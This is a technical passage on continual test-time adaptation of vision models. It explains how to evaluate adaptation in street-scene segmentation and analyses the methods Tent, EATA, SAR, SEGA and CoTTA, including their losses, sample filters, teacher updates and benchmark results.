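Testing with a single fixed order of corruptions is easy to reproduce, but it doesn't show how much the order matters. Song and colleagues ran ImageNet-C in ten different orders. CoTTA's error averaged 54.6%, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points across orders. The averages for CoTTA, EATA (the method of Niu and colleagues) and the better version of EcoTTA were within half a point of one another, so a ranking of the three based on one order would mean little.

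Repeating the sequence reveals slow damage, but nobody knows in advance how many rounds are enough. Song and colleagues ran Tent on CIFAR-100-C for 100 rounds with a low learning rate. Its error fell from 39.7% to a minimum of 36.5% after eight rounds, then rose to 38.6% by the hundredth. A ten-round test would have ended near the minimum and missed most of the rise. Sójka and colleagues saw a similar reversal with CoTTA, in which a second, slowly changing copy of the network supplies the training targets. When that copy changed very slowly, CoTTA did better than a version with a fixed copy over 20 rounds of ImageNet-C, but much worse over 100.

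Rounds also bring earlier domains back, so the test can measure whether the model kept what it learned in fog. Comparing the score on the last frames of the first fog with the score on the first frames of the second shows this more clearly than the second fog's average score, because the model may lose its fog adaptation during the night and regain it within a few hundred frames. An irregular order makes the test harder, since a method can't benefit from a fixed cycle.

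Maharana and colleagues describe two ways to make the change between domains gradual. In Continuously Changing Corruptions, the strength of each corruption changes smoothly, so the stream contains light fog before dense fog. In Continual Gradual Shifts, each image still belongs fully to one domain, but the probability of drawing from the next domain rises over time, so the stream mixes clear and foggy frames without any light fog. Gradual change can reveal a weakness in a method that relies on detecting sudden jumps, because no single step may be large enough to trigger detection. It can also make adaptation look easier than it is, since small steps keep more of the pseudo-labels correct.

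Giving every domain the same duration can hide two opposite weaknesses. A brief shower may end before a slow method has adapted, while a long night gives small errors time to build up. Continual Dynamic Change is a test design in which domains return at irregular times and for varying lengths. The sequence is drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of proportions, and a parameter δ controls how often the domain changes. Another design, Practical Test-Time Adaptation, uses δ to control the mix of classes within a batch. A small δ therefore makes the first test easier, because domains are long and stable, but the second harder, because one class dominates the batches.

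The simplest way to preserve the correlation between frames in a segmentation test is to keep them in their recorded order. Shuffling removes the similarity between neighbouring frames, which is a common cause of failure. When a batch has little variety, its normalisation statistics are unreliable, and the loss can fit the model to the few classes in view. Classification tests create correlation by sorting images by class, but this doesn't work for street frames because each one contains many classes.

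Some streams mix several domains in one batch. Statistics from two foggy and two clear frames fit neither condition well. A car that processes one frame at a time doesn't have this problem within a batch, but a server that adapts one model for a whole fleet does. Mixing can also hide the drift described earlier, which builds up during long periods of one kind of weather. A stream that alternates between conditions every few frames has no such periods.

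### Scoring a segmentation

Intersection over union (IoU) compares, for one class, the region the model predicted with the true region:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of pixels the model correctly assigned to a class, FP is the number it wrongly assigned to that class, and FN is the number of pixels in that class that it missed. mIoU is the average IoU over all classes. Suppose an image has 900 road pixels and 100 person pixels. The source model finds all the road pixels but only half the person pixels, and labels the other half "road". Its IoU is 900/950, or 94.7%, for road and 50/100, or 50%, for person. The table compares this result with two possible outcomes of adaptation.

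| Model | Road IoU | Person IoU | mIoU | Pixels correct | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source: finds all road, half the person pixels | 94.7% | 50% | 72.4% | 95% | – |
| Adapted A: finds all person pixels, but labels 50 road pixels "person" | 94.4% | 66.7% | 80.6% | 95% | 5% |
| Adapted B: labels everything "road" | 90% | 0% | 45% | 90% | 5% |

Model B no longer detects any person, yet it still labels 90% of pixels correctly. mIoU reflects this failure because it weights both classes equally. But with the 19 classes of Cityscapes, the same fall in person IoU from 50% to 0% would lower mIoU by only 2.6 points. A test of a driving model should therefore also report the IoU of each class, especially those that cover few pixels.

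The tester must also decide how to calculate IoU across frames. Suppose a model finds all 100 person pixels in one frame and misses all 10 in the next, with no false alarms. Adding up the pixels first gives an IoU of 100/110, or 91%, while averaging the two frames' IoUs gives 50%. The first method is less sensitive to small, distant people. The second relies on each frame's IoU, which is undefined when the class is neither present nor predicted. The tester must use the same method for every model and every round.

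### Scores on the stream

The basic score is mIoU over the stream, computed from the predictions the model made as each frame arrived. Comparing it with the source model's score on the same frames shows whether adaptation has helped so far. But a single average can hide a collapse. In the four-weather test by Song and colleagues, Tent's mIoU averaged 42.9 over rounds 1, 4, 7 and 10, against 37.2 for the source model, but it was 29.9 in round 10.

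Scores per round show such a decline, and scores per domain show where it happens. By round 10, Tent had fallen below the source model in brightness, fog and frost but was still well ahead in snow, where the source model scored only 4.1. However, these scores don't separate forgetting from error accumulation.

To separate the kinds of loss, the tester can save copies of the model along the way and run each copy, without further training, on held-out images from every domain. Let m(t, d) be the mIoU on domain d of the copy saved at time t, with t = 0 for the source model. Then

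- loss on the source domain = m(0, clear) − m(t, clear)
- loss on an earlier domain, such as fog = m(end of fog, fog) − m(t, fog)
- loss on the current domain relative to the source model = m(0, d) − m(t, d)

A positive value means the model has got worse. The third difference corresponds to collapse. The first two can be positive even while the score on the current stream looks good.

### A stable score is not a source check

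Suppose a model scores 75 on clear images before the stream starts. During the first round, its weights settle at values that suit bad weather, and its score on clear images falls to 60. If the weights barely move after that, its score on the stream will stay about the same in every later round, and its score on clear images will stay near 60. The flat curve shows that the model has stopped getting worse on the images in the stream, but it provides no evidence about clear images if the stream contains none.

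EcoTTA's mIoU hardly changed over ten rounds of Cityscapes-C, and Song and colleagues concluded that the method avoids catastrophic forgetting. But results on four weather corruptions cannot establish that for clean street scenes. They did run a proper source check on CIFAR-100, testing the model on the clean test set after each corruption without updating it. Tent's error on the clean images rose as the stream went on, while EcoTTA's stayed steady. This is good evidence for small-image classification, but it does not replace the same check on Cityscapes.

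"Without updating" needs a precise definition in a network with batch normalisation. Experiments by Li Combeau and colleagues showed that a model can score badly on clear images simply because its normalisation layers still hold statistics from fog. The tester should therefore run the check twice. The first run keeps the statistics from the stream and measures how the model would perform if adaptation stopped now. The second recomputes the statistics on clear images and shows how much of the loss is due to the weights. Both runs should use a copy of the model so that the check images do not affect the one adapting to the stream.

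### Negative flips and feature rank

The negative flip rate counts the predictions that the source model got right and the adapted model gets wrong:

NFR = (1/N) Σ 1(source prediction = label, and adapted prediction ≠ label)

N is the number of test samples, and in segmentation each pixel is a sample. The term 1(…) equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Total accuracy can hide newly wrong predictions because it changes by the share of newly correct predictions minus the negative flip rate. Model A in the table is as accurate as the source model, even though it misclassifies 50 pixels that the source model got right, because it corrects 50 others.

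Sójka and colleagues found that CoTTA's negative flip rate rose from round to round even though, on some long streams, it was the most accurate method they tested. They took the rise as a sign that CoTTA might collapse on a longer stream. A rising negative flip rate can therefore be a sign of trouble while average accuracy is still high.

In segmentation, an overall rate can hide the loss of a whole class. Models A and B both have a rate of 5%, although one has improved and the other now misses every person. Calculating the rate for each class shows the difference. The rate also can't exceed the source model's accuracy, so it stays low in snow, where the source model gets little right. Measuring it on the stream shows damage to the source model's correct predictions in bad weather, but measuring damage to its performance in clear weather requires clear images.

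Effective rank measures how varied a model's internal features are, and it needs no labels. Sójka and colleagues took 150 images, balanced across domains, and recorded the features that the adapting model computed for them every 50 batches. They arranged these features in a matrix and calculated its singular values σᵢ, which measure how strongly the features vary along each of a set of independent directions. With pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ, the effective rank is

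exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Two equally strong directions give an effective rank of 2. If one has 90% of the total and the other 10%, it is about 1.4. A sharp drop means the model is representing different images in increasingly similar ways, as expected when classes merge.

Effective rank fell sharply in four of six cases of collapse, for example by half, but only slightly in the other two. A sharp drop is therefore a useful warning, but a steady value doesn't prove that the model still works well. Effective rank also can't show which domain or class has got worse. These measurements come from whole-image classification.

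### A minimum protocol

A test of adaptation and forgetting in street scenes needs at least the following steps.

1. Run the unchanged source model on the whole stream and on held-out clear images. Without these scores, the tester can identify neither collapse nor source forgetting.

2. Run a baseline that recomputes the normalisation statistics but trains nothing, with the same batch size as the method under test. On Cityscapes-C, this step alone raised the average mIoU in the test by Song and colleagues from 37.2 to 53.6. EcoTTA reached 55.3, so about nine-tenths of its gain over the source model required no training in use. In a network without batch normalisation, this baseline is the same as the source model.

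3. Run a simple adaptation method that returns to the source weights at fixed intervals. RDumb, a method of this kind, had the highest average accuracy over five long classification streams in the comparison by Sójka and colleagues at batch size 64. Choose the interval in advance, and make sure the resets don't coincide with changes of weather, which would give the baseline information that a deployed system lacks.

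4. Repeat the sequence for at least 20 rounds, in several orders, and include one stream with uneven durations and frames in their recorded order. Record the mIoU of each domain and class in each round. If a curve is still falling at the end, extend the run, since some failures appear only between 20 and 100 rounds.

5. After every round, copy the model and test the copy on held-out clear images, once with the statistics from the stream and once with recomputed statistics. Then continue the stream with the original. If 250 Cityscapes validation scenes supply four kinds of weather for 20 rounds, the model adapts to 20,000 frames. Checking the other 250 scenes twice per round adds 10,000 predictions and no training.

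## Adapting only the normalisation layers

Recomputing the normalisation statistics is the smallest adaptation method because it trains no weights, and it also serves as a baseline in tests. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) measured its performance on ImageNet-C in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020) proposed the same step in the same month.

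### Mixing source and test statistics

Statistics from a few test images are unreliable, so Schneider and colleagues combine them with the stored ones:

μ = N/(N + n) · μₛ + n/(N + n) · μₜ

σ² = N/(N + n) · σₛ² + n/(N + n) · σₜ²

Here μₛ and σₛ² are the source statistics, μₜ and σₜ² are computed from n test images, and N is the weight given to the source statistics, measured in images. With N = 0 the layer uses only the test statistics, and with a very large N it behaves much as it does in the source model. For batches of fewer than 32 images, the researchers recommend an N between 8 and 128.

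On the original ImageNet-C scale, where AlexNet's error is 100, a ResNet-50's error fell from 76.7 to 62.2 when its normalisation statistics were computed from all the images of each corruption and severity. A single image lowered the error to 71.4 when its statistics were combined with the source statistics. Without the source statistics, the network needed about eight images to beat the unadapted model, and the gains levelled off after 16 to 32.

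A large N guards against a bad estimate but preserves much of the mismatch. In the earlier edge-channel example, the source statistics normalised the foggy pedestrian's outline to −0.5 instead of +2. With N = 16, one foggy frame raises this value only to −0.45, and sixteen frames raise it to 0.

Some source models gain little from recomputed normalisation statistics. The statistics improved the score of a large network trained on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7, where lower is better. With the same network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the score barely changed, from 51.7 to 51.6, and a bigger version got worse, from 45.7 to 47.3.

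### When the estimate is poor

The mean of n independent values with variance σ² has a variance of σ²/n, so small batches give noisy statistics. If the values have an average pairwise correlation of r, the variance becomes σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. This approaches rσ² instead of zero as n grows, so more values help only up to a point. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, add that a batch dominated by a few classes biases the statistics towards those classes.

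Mixed batches cause a different error, which a larger sample can't fix. Suppose half the frames in a batch are clear and half are foggy. The edge channel then has a mean of 3 and a variance of 3.125, so the pedestrian's outline comes out as 2.8 in the clear frames and 0 in the foggy ones, instead of 2 in both.

A segmentation model in a car usually gets a batch of one image. The layer averages over every position in the frame, but all the pixels show one scene, so they are correlated. If their average correlation is 0.01 (an invented figure), 518,400 pixels estimate the statistics of foggy streets in general only about as well as 100 independent pixels would. The statistics also depend on content, so when a lorry pulls in and fills half the frame, they change although the weather hasn't. This can alter the labels of pixels the lorry doesn't touch. The advantage of using only the current frame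 is that no mismatch carries over when the weather changes.

Several methods try to get better statistics from single images:

- *Continual BatchNorm Adaptation (CBNA) for Semantic Segmentation* (2022) mixes the current frame's statistics with those of the source, layer by layer, during a single forward pass. An earlier mixing scheme needed a second pass for each frame.
- *Generalizable Model-agnostic Semantic Segmentation via Target-specific Normalization* (2020) keeps a bank of test images and selects from it by visual style to enlarge the sample. This raised the time per image from 0.12 to 0.34 seconds.
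- MemBN, which Xiao and Snoek describe, stores a queue of recent batch statistics instead of images. A queue filled in fog will still contain fog statistics for a while after the weather clears.
- Hu, Uzunbas and colleagues (2021), in *MixNorm*, estimate the statistics from a single sample, because earlier methods assumed large batches from one domain.

The mixing weight is hard to choose without labels. *DomainAdaptor* (2023) sets it from distances between statistics, and relies more on the source statistics when the batch is closer to the source than a single image is to the batch. *Medical Image Segmentation with InTEnt* (2024) runs the model with a range of mixtures and combines the predictions. It also reports that training the scale and shift on a single medical image hardly changed the result, which is why it adjusts the statistics instead.

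### Tent, step by step

Tent starts by discarding the source statistics and freezing every weight except the scales γ and shifts β. It then processes each batch in five steps:

1. In the forward pass, each normalisation layer in turn computes μ and σ from the batch, normalises its inputs and applies the current γ and β.
2. The output probabilities give the predicted labels, which the system uses immediately.
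3. Tent averages the entropy H over all predictions, which in segmentation means all pixels.
4. The backward pass computes the gradients. For a channel with output y = γx̂ + β, they are ∂H/∂γ = Σ (∂H/∂y) · x̂ and ∂H/∂β = Σ ∂H/∂y, summed over all images and positions.
5. Tent subtracts a small multiple of these gradients from γ and β, ready for the next batch.

Training only the normalisation layers doesn't cut computation in proportion to the number of weights frozen, because the gradient still has to pass back through the frozen layers to reach the early normalisation layers.

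Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues deliberately trained only γ and β in Tent. When they let entropy minimisation change all the weights, the result never beat the unadapted model. Training only γ and β gave an error of 44.0% on ImageNet-C, compared with 49.9% from recomputing the normalisation statistics alone. But Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8% on a harder shift, from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers.

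The scales and shifts are under 1% of the weights, yet each acts on a whole channel in every image. Setting a scale γ to zero erases whatever its channel detects. Adapting only these parameters can therefore still produce a network that labels everything "road". *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* reports a rapid failure of this kind. Tent ran through the corruptions of ImageNet-C at severity 5 without resets, and after the first three, its accuracy had dropped to 0% on both corrupted and clean images.

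### EATA's sample selection

EATA, the method introduced in that paper, trains on fewer samples. It multiplies the entropy loss of each sample x by a weight:

S(x) = exp(E₀ − H(x)) if H(x) < E₀ and cos(p(x), m) < ε; otherwise S(x) = 0

The first condition rejects uncertain predictions. The threshold E₀ is 0.4 ln C, which is 40% of the highest possible entropy for C classes. Among the accepted samples, more confident ones get more weight. The second condition rejects redundant samples by comparing the prediction p(x) with m, a running average of the predictions already used for training. EATA also penalises changes to important weights, and the version without this penalty is called ETA.

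On ImageNet photographs with severe Gaussian noise, rejecting uncertain samples lowered the error from Tent's 71.6% to 65.7% and the number of training samples from 50,000 to 26,694. Rejecting redundant samples as well lowered these to 65.0% and 19,121. The run time fell much less, from 113 to 102 seconds, partly because the implementation runs the selected images through the network a second time. In segmentation, the method saves a backward pass only if it rejects every pixel in the frame.

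Selecting which images to adapt on, as ETA does, can't correct normalisation statistics estimated from too few images. With batches of one image, Tent and ETA fell to 0.1% accuracy, compared with 2.2% for the unadapted network. Keeping a sliding window of the latest 64 images raised ETA to 32.4%, but the system then has to store and reprocess those images.

### Rare classes and confident errors

For the 19 classes of Cityscapes, the entropy threshold E₀ is about 1.18. The model wrongly labels the foggy coat pixel "building", giving that label a probability of 40%. The pixel's entropy is 1.08, so it passes the filter. The threshold rises with the total number of classes, but the model is confusing only three of them here.

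A pixel wrongly labelled "building" with 98% probability also passes EATA's filter and gets a weight of 2.9, the same as a correct prediction with the same probabilities. The entropy gradient is small for such a certain prediction, so errors at around 82% probability are more dangerous. With two competing classes, the gradient is largest there, and EATA's weight doubles it.

Fog tends to make predictions uncertain first on small, distant and low-contrast objects. Rejecting uncertain pixels is therefore likely to remove a larger share of the pixels on people and poles than on road and sky, and the shared scales and shifts will mostly fit the large classes. The EATA tests measure overall accuracy on whole images, so they don't show how large this effect is in street scenes.

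The redundancy filter works in the opposite direction. Suppose the average prediction is 40% road, 30% building, 20% vegetation, 9% sky and 1% person. A pixel predicted as road with full confidence then has a cosine similarity of 0.73 to the average, while one predicted as person with full confidence has 0.02. At a threshold of 0.4, the value EATA uses for ten-class images, the filter drops the road pixel and keeps the person pixel. This helps if the pixel really shows a person, but it also favours false alarms. A developer can monitor both effects without labels by logging the share of accepted pixels for each predicted class.

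*Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) introduces EATA-C, a successor to EATA that aims to reduce overconfidence. EATA-C adds a consistency loss and a term that can raise or lower a prediction's entropy. On ImageNet-C, with a reset before each corruption, it reached 65.9% accuracy and a calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 3.3%. The consistency loss alone gave 65.6% accuracy and the same calibration error, so in this test the other parts mainly reduced the number of training samples.

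### Layer and group normalisation

Group normalisation computes a mean and variance from each group of channels within one image. Like layer normalisation, it stores no statistics and does not depend on the other images in a batch, so only γ and β are left to adapt in either type.

These layers are a safer choice when batches are small or mixed, but they can reduce accuracy when good batch statistics are available. In tests by Schneider and colleagues, a ResNet-50 with group normalisation scored 72.4 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better. A ResNet-50 with batch normalisation scored 76.7 without adaptation and 62.2 with recomputed statistics.

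Entropy minimisation can still make these networks collapse. Niu and colleagues followed a group-normalised ResNet-50 as Tent adapted it to severe Gaussian noise. As the network began to give every image the same label, the gradient's size jumped and then fell almost to zero. Under moderate noise, the gradient's size stayed in a stable range. They tried capping the gradient, but a low cap removed nearly all the benefit of adaptation and a higher one allowed collapse.

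Their method, SAR, uses entropy as a stand-in for gradient size, since samples with high entropy include many of those with large gradients. It rejects samples above EATA's threshold, without the extra weighting. Some confident samples also have large gradients, so SAR makes the network less sensitive to them by minimising the worst entropy within a small distance ρ of the current weights:

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of H(x; θ + δ) ]

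It approximates this in two steps. It first moves uphill from θ to θ + ρg/‖g‖, where g is the entropy gradient at θ. It then computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original θ. This steers the weights towards a flat minimum, where a bad update changes the entropy very little.

But a collapsed network, whose entropy is close to zero, can also be in a flat region. SAR therefore restores the original γ and β when a running average of the entropy falls below a small threshold. This detects a network whose predictions are all highly confident, but not one whose predictions are wrong and uncertain.

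Niu and colleagues tested these parts on a vision transformer, with images arriving in class order. Average accuracy was 47.6% with entropy minimisation alone, 53.1% with the filter added and 54.5% with the search for flat minima as well. Adding the recovery rule raised it to 58.2%, and all of that gain came from images with snow (19.7% to 49.1%) and frost (22.1% to 48.3%). *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), a follow-up on SAR, again reports that the filter and flat minima stabilise adaptation except on snow and frost.

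The table gives accuracy in percent on ImageNet-C at severity 5, from the main comparison by Niu and colleagues.

| Network | Method | One image at a time | Images in class order | 15 corruptions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | none | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| | Tent | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| | EATA | 0.1 | 0.9 | 26.8 |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | none | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 |
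| | Tent | 21.5 | 22.0 | 13.4 |
| | EATA | 36.5 | 31.6 | 38.1 |
| | SAR | 34.5 | 37.2 | 38.3 |
| ViT-Base, layer normalisation | none | 29.9 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| | Tent | 47.7 | 47.3 | 16.5 |
| | EATA | 46.6 | 49.9 | 55.7 |
| | SAR | 56.3 | 58.0 | 57.1 |

With batch normalisation and one image at a time, Tent and EATA both scored 0.1%, the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes. Replacing the normalisation layers fixed this, but Tent was still less accurate than the unadapted group-normalised network in all three tests, and on the mixed stream it was also less accurate than the unadapted transformer. EATA did better, but it used 2,000 extra images from the source domain to compute its penalty. A car's camera stream resembles the class-ordered test more than a shuffled one, since neighbouring frames show much the same objects.

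### Entropy sensitivity in the strict online setting

SAR lost its advantage in a later test. In *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting*, Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted a vision transformer to one image at a time, without source data or stored images. On ImageNet-C, the unadapted model had 55.8% error, Tent 43.8% and SAR 46.1%. SAR did worse than Tent largely because its error reached 82.0% on fog and 99.6% on contrast. RDumb, which resets the model at fixed intervals, did better than both, at 40.8%.

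The researchers' own method, SEGA, doesn't judge a prediction by its entropy alone. It measures how much the entropy changes when part of the image disappears. For each image it makes two more versions, with random blocks covering about 10% and 20% of the area, and computes

s = ½ ( |H₁ − H₀| + |H₂ − H₁| )

H₀ is the entropy for the full image, and H₁ and H₂ are the entropies for the two erased versions. If the entropies are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the sensitivity s is 0.25. The idea is that a prediction based on solid evidence should change little when a small amount of information is lost, whereas a model close to collapse makes confident predictions that are easily disrupted. The paper presents this as a heuristic supported by experiments, not as a proven property.

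SEGA resets the model to the source weights when a running average of s exceeds seven times its lowest value so far, though never in the first 50 steps. Once it has collected 2,048 scores, it also skips training on the least sensitive fifth of images, judged against all scores so far. On the remaining images, it trains the predictions from the three versions to agree and lowers their entropy, changing 0.03% of the weights, the same share as SAR.

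SEGA's selection is almost the reverse of EATA's, because it skips the most stable predictions and trains on the fragile ones. SEGA probably skips a confident error that survives erasing, so it neither reinforces nor corrects it. Fragile errors stay in training, where the model's own predictions still serve as targets.

SEGA's error on ImageNet-C was 37.1%, the lowest in the comparison. The researchers had tuned its settings on that benchmark and kept them fixed for CIFAR-10-C, so CIFAR-10-C is a fairer test. There SEGA had 10.8% error, compared with 15.5% for RDumb and 11.1% for M2A, an earlier method that also hides parts of the image. On an ImageNet-C stream that switched between types of corruption from image to image, M2A collapsed to 89.6% error, while SEGA had 39.7% and RDumb 41.5%.

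Most of SEGA's stability comes from resetting. The table shows the error in percent when the researchers removed its two controls.

| Version of SEGA | ImageNet-C | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Neither control | 62.2 | 17.4 |
| Sample selection only | 49.0 | 67.0 |
| Resets only | 37.7 | 11.1 |
| Both | 37.1 | 10.8 |

Without resets, sample selection helped on one benchmark and did severe damage on the other, which is a reason not to rely on any filter alone. The resets also have a weakness, because their baseline is the lowest sensitivity so far and it never expires. An easy stretch of clear road could set a baseline that a healthy model can't meet at night, causing resets that discard useful adaptation.

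SEGA also took 224 seconds on a task that took the unadapted model 44 seconds, RDumb 87 and SAR 163. It trained on only about 69% of the ImageNet-C images, but ran three forward passes on every image.

The experiments cover only whole-image classification, and the sensitivity score would need changes to work on street scenes. An erased block may cover the only pedestrian in the frame, and the entropy of those pixels should then rise even if the model is working well.

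## Training on the model's own predictions with a student and a teacher

In Tent, EATA and SAR, one network makes the predictions and supplies its own training signal, so a bad update immediately affects the next one. CoTTA, by Wang, Fink and colleagues, uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. It trains the student by gradient descent on the teacher's pseudo-labels. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, so a single bad update barely changes the teacher.

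### CoTTA's learning step

Both copies start with the source weights, and CoTTA also keeps a third copy that never changes. It processes each batch in five steps:

1. The teacher predicts class probabilities for the unaltered images. The most probable class is the system's output.
2. The unchanged source copy predicts the same images. If its confidence reaches a set threshold, the teacher's probabilities become the training target. Otherwise, the teacher also predicts several altered versions of each image, and the average of those predictions becomes the target.
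3. The student predicts the images, and one step of gradient descent reduces the cross-entropy between the target and the student's prediction. This step can change every trainable weight, not just the scales and shifts.
4. Each teacher weight moves slightly towards the matching student weight.
5. CoTTA resets a small random share of the student's weights to their source values.

The source model's confidence roughly measures how far an image is from the training conditions. Wang, Fink and colleagues added the threshold because random alterations sometimes lowered accuracy on confident images. However, if the source model is confidently wrong about a foggy frame, its confidence still passes the threshold, and the teacher predicts without the altered views.

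CoTTA makes 32 versions of each small CIFAR photograph, with random changes to colour, geometry, blur and noise. For street scenes, it resizes each frame by seven factors between 0.5 and 2 and also uses mirrored copies. It must return the predictions for these copies to the original size and orientation before averaging them, so that they line up pixel by pixel.

On CIFAR-10-C, Wang, Fink and colleagues added CoTTA's parts one at a time. Tent's average error was 20.7%. The moving-average teacher alone gave 18.3%, adding altered views reduced this to 17.4%, and adding random resets reduced it to 16.2%. The first comparison doesn't isolate the teacher's effect, because Tent trains under 1% of the weights and CoTTA trains all of them. Later in the stream, CoTTA without the random resets did worse than a version of Tent that reset at every change of corruption. On contrast, the twelfth corruption,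 their errors were 13.6% and 12.1%. Wang, Fink and colleagues concluded that errors still build up even when the pseudo-labels are more accurate.

### The loss at each pixel

In segmentation, every pixel has its own target, and the loss is the average over all P pixels:

L = −(1/P) Σᵢ Σ_c qᵢ(c) log pᵢ(c)

Here qᵢ(c) is the target probability of class c at pixel i, and pᵢ(c) is the student's. The algorithm holds q fixed, so the loss gradient with respect to the student's score for class c is proportional to pᵢ(c) − qᵢ(c).

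For the foggy coat pixel, the student's probabilities are 0.40 for "building", 0.35 for "person" and 0.25 for "pole". Suppose the teacher's average over the resized frames is 0.34, 0.46 and 0.20 (invented figures), perhaps because the person is easier to recognise in the enlarged versions. The differences p − q are then 0.06, −0.11 and 0.05. Gradient descent subtracts them, so the score for "person" rises and the other two fall. Entropy minimisation would have raised "building" most. But if the teacher's average were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, "building" would also have the highest probability in the target, and the update would reinforce the mistake.

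As with entropy, small objects contribute little to this average. They can also have little effect on the confidence test if the developer applies it to a whole frame, because confidently labelled road and sky could raise the frame's confidence above the threshold while the pixels on the person remain uncertain. Testing each pixel separately avoids this.

Some later methods keep the student and teacher but change the loss. Ni, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining Consistent Inter-Class Topology in Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, use a symmetric version that adds a second cross-entropy with the two roles exchanged:

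L = −Σ q(c) log p(c) − Σ p(c) log q(c)

If the teacher and student agree exactly on the coat pixel, the first term has no gradient. The second has the gradient −pₖ(log pₖ + H), which is the entropy gradient derived earlier, so it again raises "building" most. The symmetric loss therefore brings back some of the self-reinforcement that a separate teacher can avoid. Ni and colleagues combine this loss with others, including one that pushes the average features of different classes apart.

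### What the moving average keeps

The teacher's update is

θ′ₙ = βθ′ₙ₋₁ + (1 − β)θₙ

where θ′ₙ and θₙ are the teacher's and the student's weights after step n. The factor β, usually 0.999, is the share of the old teacher that survives each update. Notation varies between papers. Hoang and colleagues, for example, specify the update rate instead, so their equivalent of 0.999 is 0.001.

Substituting the same formula for θ′ₙ₋₁, then for θ′ₙ₋₂, and so on back to the start gives

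θ′ₙ = βⁿθ₀ + (1 − β) Σ βⁿ⁻ⁱθᵢ, summed over i from 1 to n

The source weights θ₀ therefore have a direct share of βⁿ. One round of ImageNet-C has 75,000 images, or about 1,172 batches of 64, so the share after one round is 0.999¹¹⁷², or 31%. After 20 rounds, it is below one part in a billion.

The decay depends on the number of updates, not the number of images. With batches of 10, one round takes 7,500 updates and leaves only 0.06%. In a car that updates on every frame at 30 frames per second, the share would halve every 23 seconds.

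Sójka and colleagues derive the same formula and conclude that the teacher eventually loses its anchor in the source model. The formula alone doesn't prove this, because the student weights θᵢ may themselves be close to θ₀. Subtracting θ₀ from both sides gives

θ′ₙ − θ₀ = (1 − β) Σ βⁿ⁻ⁱ(θᵢ − θ₀)

The coefficients on the right add up to less than 1, so the teacher is never farther from the source weights than the student's greatest distance from them so far. If the student stays near the source, the teacher does too, however small the direct share becomes.

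CoTTA's results on ACDC show that a tiny direct share of the original weights in the teacher does not necessarily lower the score on the stream. The model adapted to 400 images from each of the four conditions, one image at a time, for a total of 16,000 updates over ten rounds. With a factor of 0.999, the direct share would have fallen to about one part in nine million by the end. The mIoU in fog still barely changed, from 70.9 in the first round to 70.8 in the tenth.

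For the teacher to drift, the student must drift first. Let uⱼ be the total change in the student's weights at step j, including any resets. The teacher's weights are then

θ′ₙ = θ₀ + Σ (1 − βⁿ⁻ʲ⁺¹)uⱼ, summed over j from 1 to n

With a moving-average factor of 0.999, the teacher absorbs half of each change in the student within 693 steps and 99% within about 4,600. Changes that soon cancel out barely affect the teacher. Steady drift, whether harmful or useful, is only delayed, and the teacher eventually follows the student about 999 steps behind.

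Sójka and colleagues divide each update to the student into the step that correct labels would have produced and an error caused by wrong pseudo-labels. When these errors reach the teacher, its pseudo-labels get worse and cause larger errors in the student. This feedback loop is plausible, but the algebra doesn't show that the errors outweigh the useful steps. Whether they do depends on the loss, the learning rate and the data stream, so it has to be tested by experiment.

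### Freezing the teacher

Sójka and colleagues broke the loop by setting β to 1, so the teacher kept its source weights throughout the stream. The student continued to train, and its predictions became the system's output. Both copies still updated their batch normalisation statistics, so the teacher's predictions could differ from the source model's.

The first experiment used only each method's loss, without resets, memory or other safeguards. The consistency loss, taken from CoTTA, trains the student to match the teacher's prediction for an altered version of the image. The contrastive loss comes from AdaContrast, another student-teacher method, and brings the features of two views of the same image closer together while pushing those of different images apart. The table gives the student's accuracy in percent. CCC is a stream of 7.5 million corrupted images with no repetition.

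| Loss | Teacher | ImageNet-C, 1 round | ImageNet-C, 20 rounds | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | – | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Consistency | moving | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| | frozen | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive | moving | 35.5 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| | frozen | 35.4 | 36.9 | 31.8 |

After one round, the two kinds of teacher gave similar results. With the moving teacher, accuracy began to fall after the second round for the consistency loss and after the third for the contrastive loss.

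The frozen teacher prevented collapse, but the student may have learned little from the consistency loss. In Sójka and colleagues' main comparison, recomputing the normalisation statistics without training gave 31.4% over 20 rounds of ImageNet-C and 27.3% on CCC, at the standard batch size of 64. If the loss-only test used the same batch size, the consistency loss added nothing to these scores. The contrastive loss added about five points.

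The second experiment froze the teacher in four complete methods: AdaContrast, CoTTA, RoTTA and PETAL, a variant of CoTTA with extra protection for the source weights. The table gives accuracy in percent at batch size 64. Each stream except CCC repeats its usual sequence 20 times. ImageNet-R and DomainNet-126 contain changes of style rather than artificial corruptions.

| Method | Teacher | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | DomainNet-126 | CCC |
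|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | – | 56.5 | 18.0 | 36.2 | 54.7 | 16.8 |
| Recomputed statistics | – | 79.1 | 31.4 | 39.6 | 54.4 | 27.3 |
| AdaContrast | moving | 81.8 | 18.8 | 26.5 | 61.7 | 2.4 |
| | frozen | 85.4 | 40.4 | 38.1 | 64.4 | 23.6 |
| CoTTA | moving | 56.0 | 52.8 | 50.5 | 45.6 | 8.3 |
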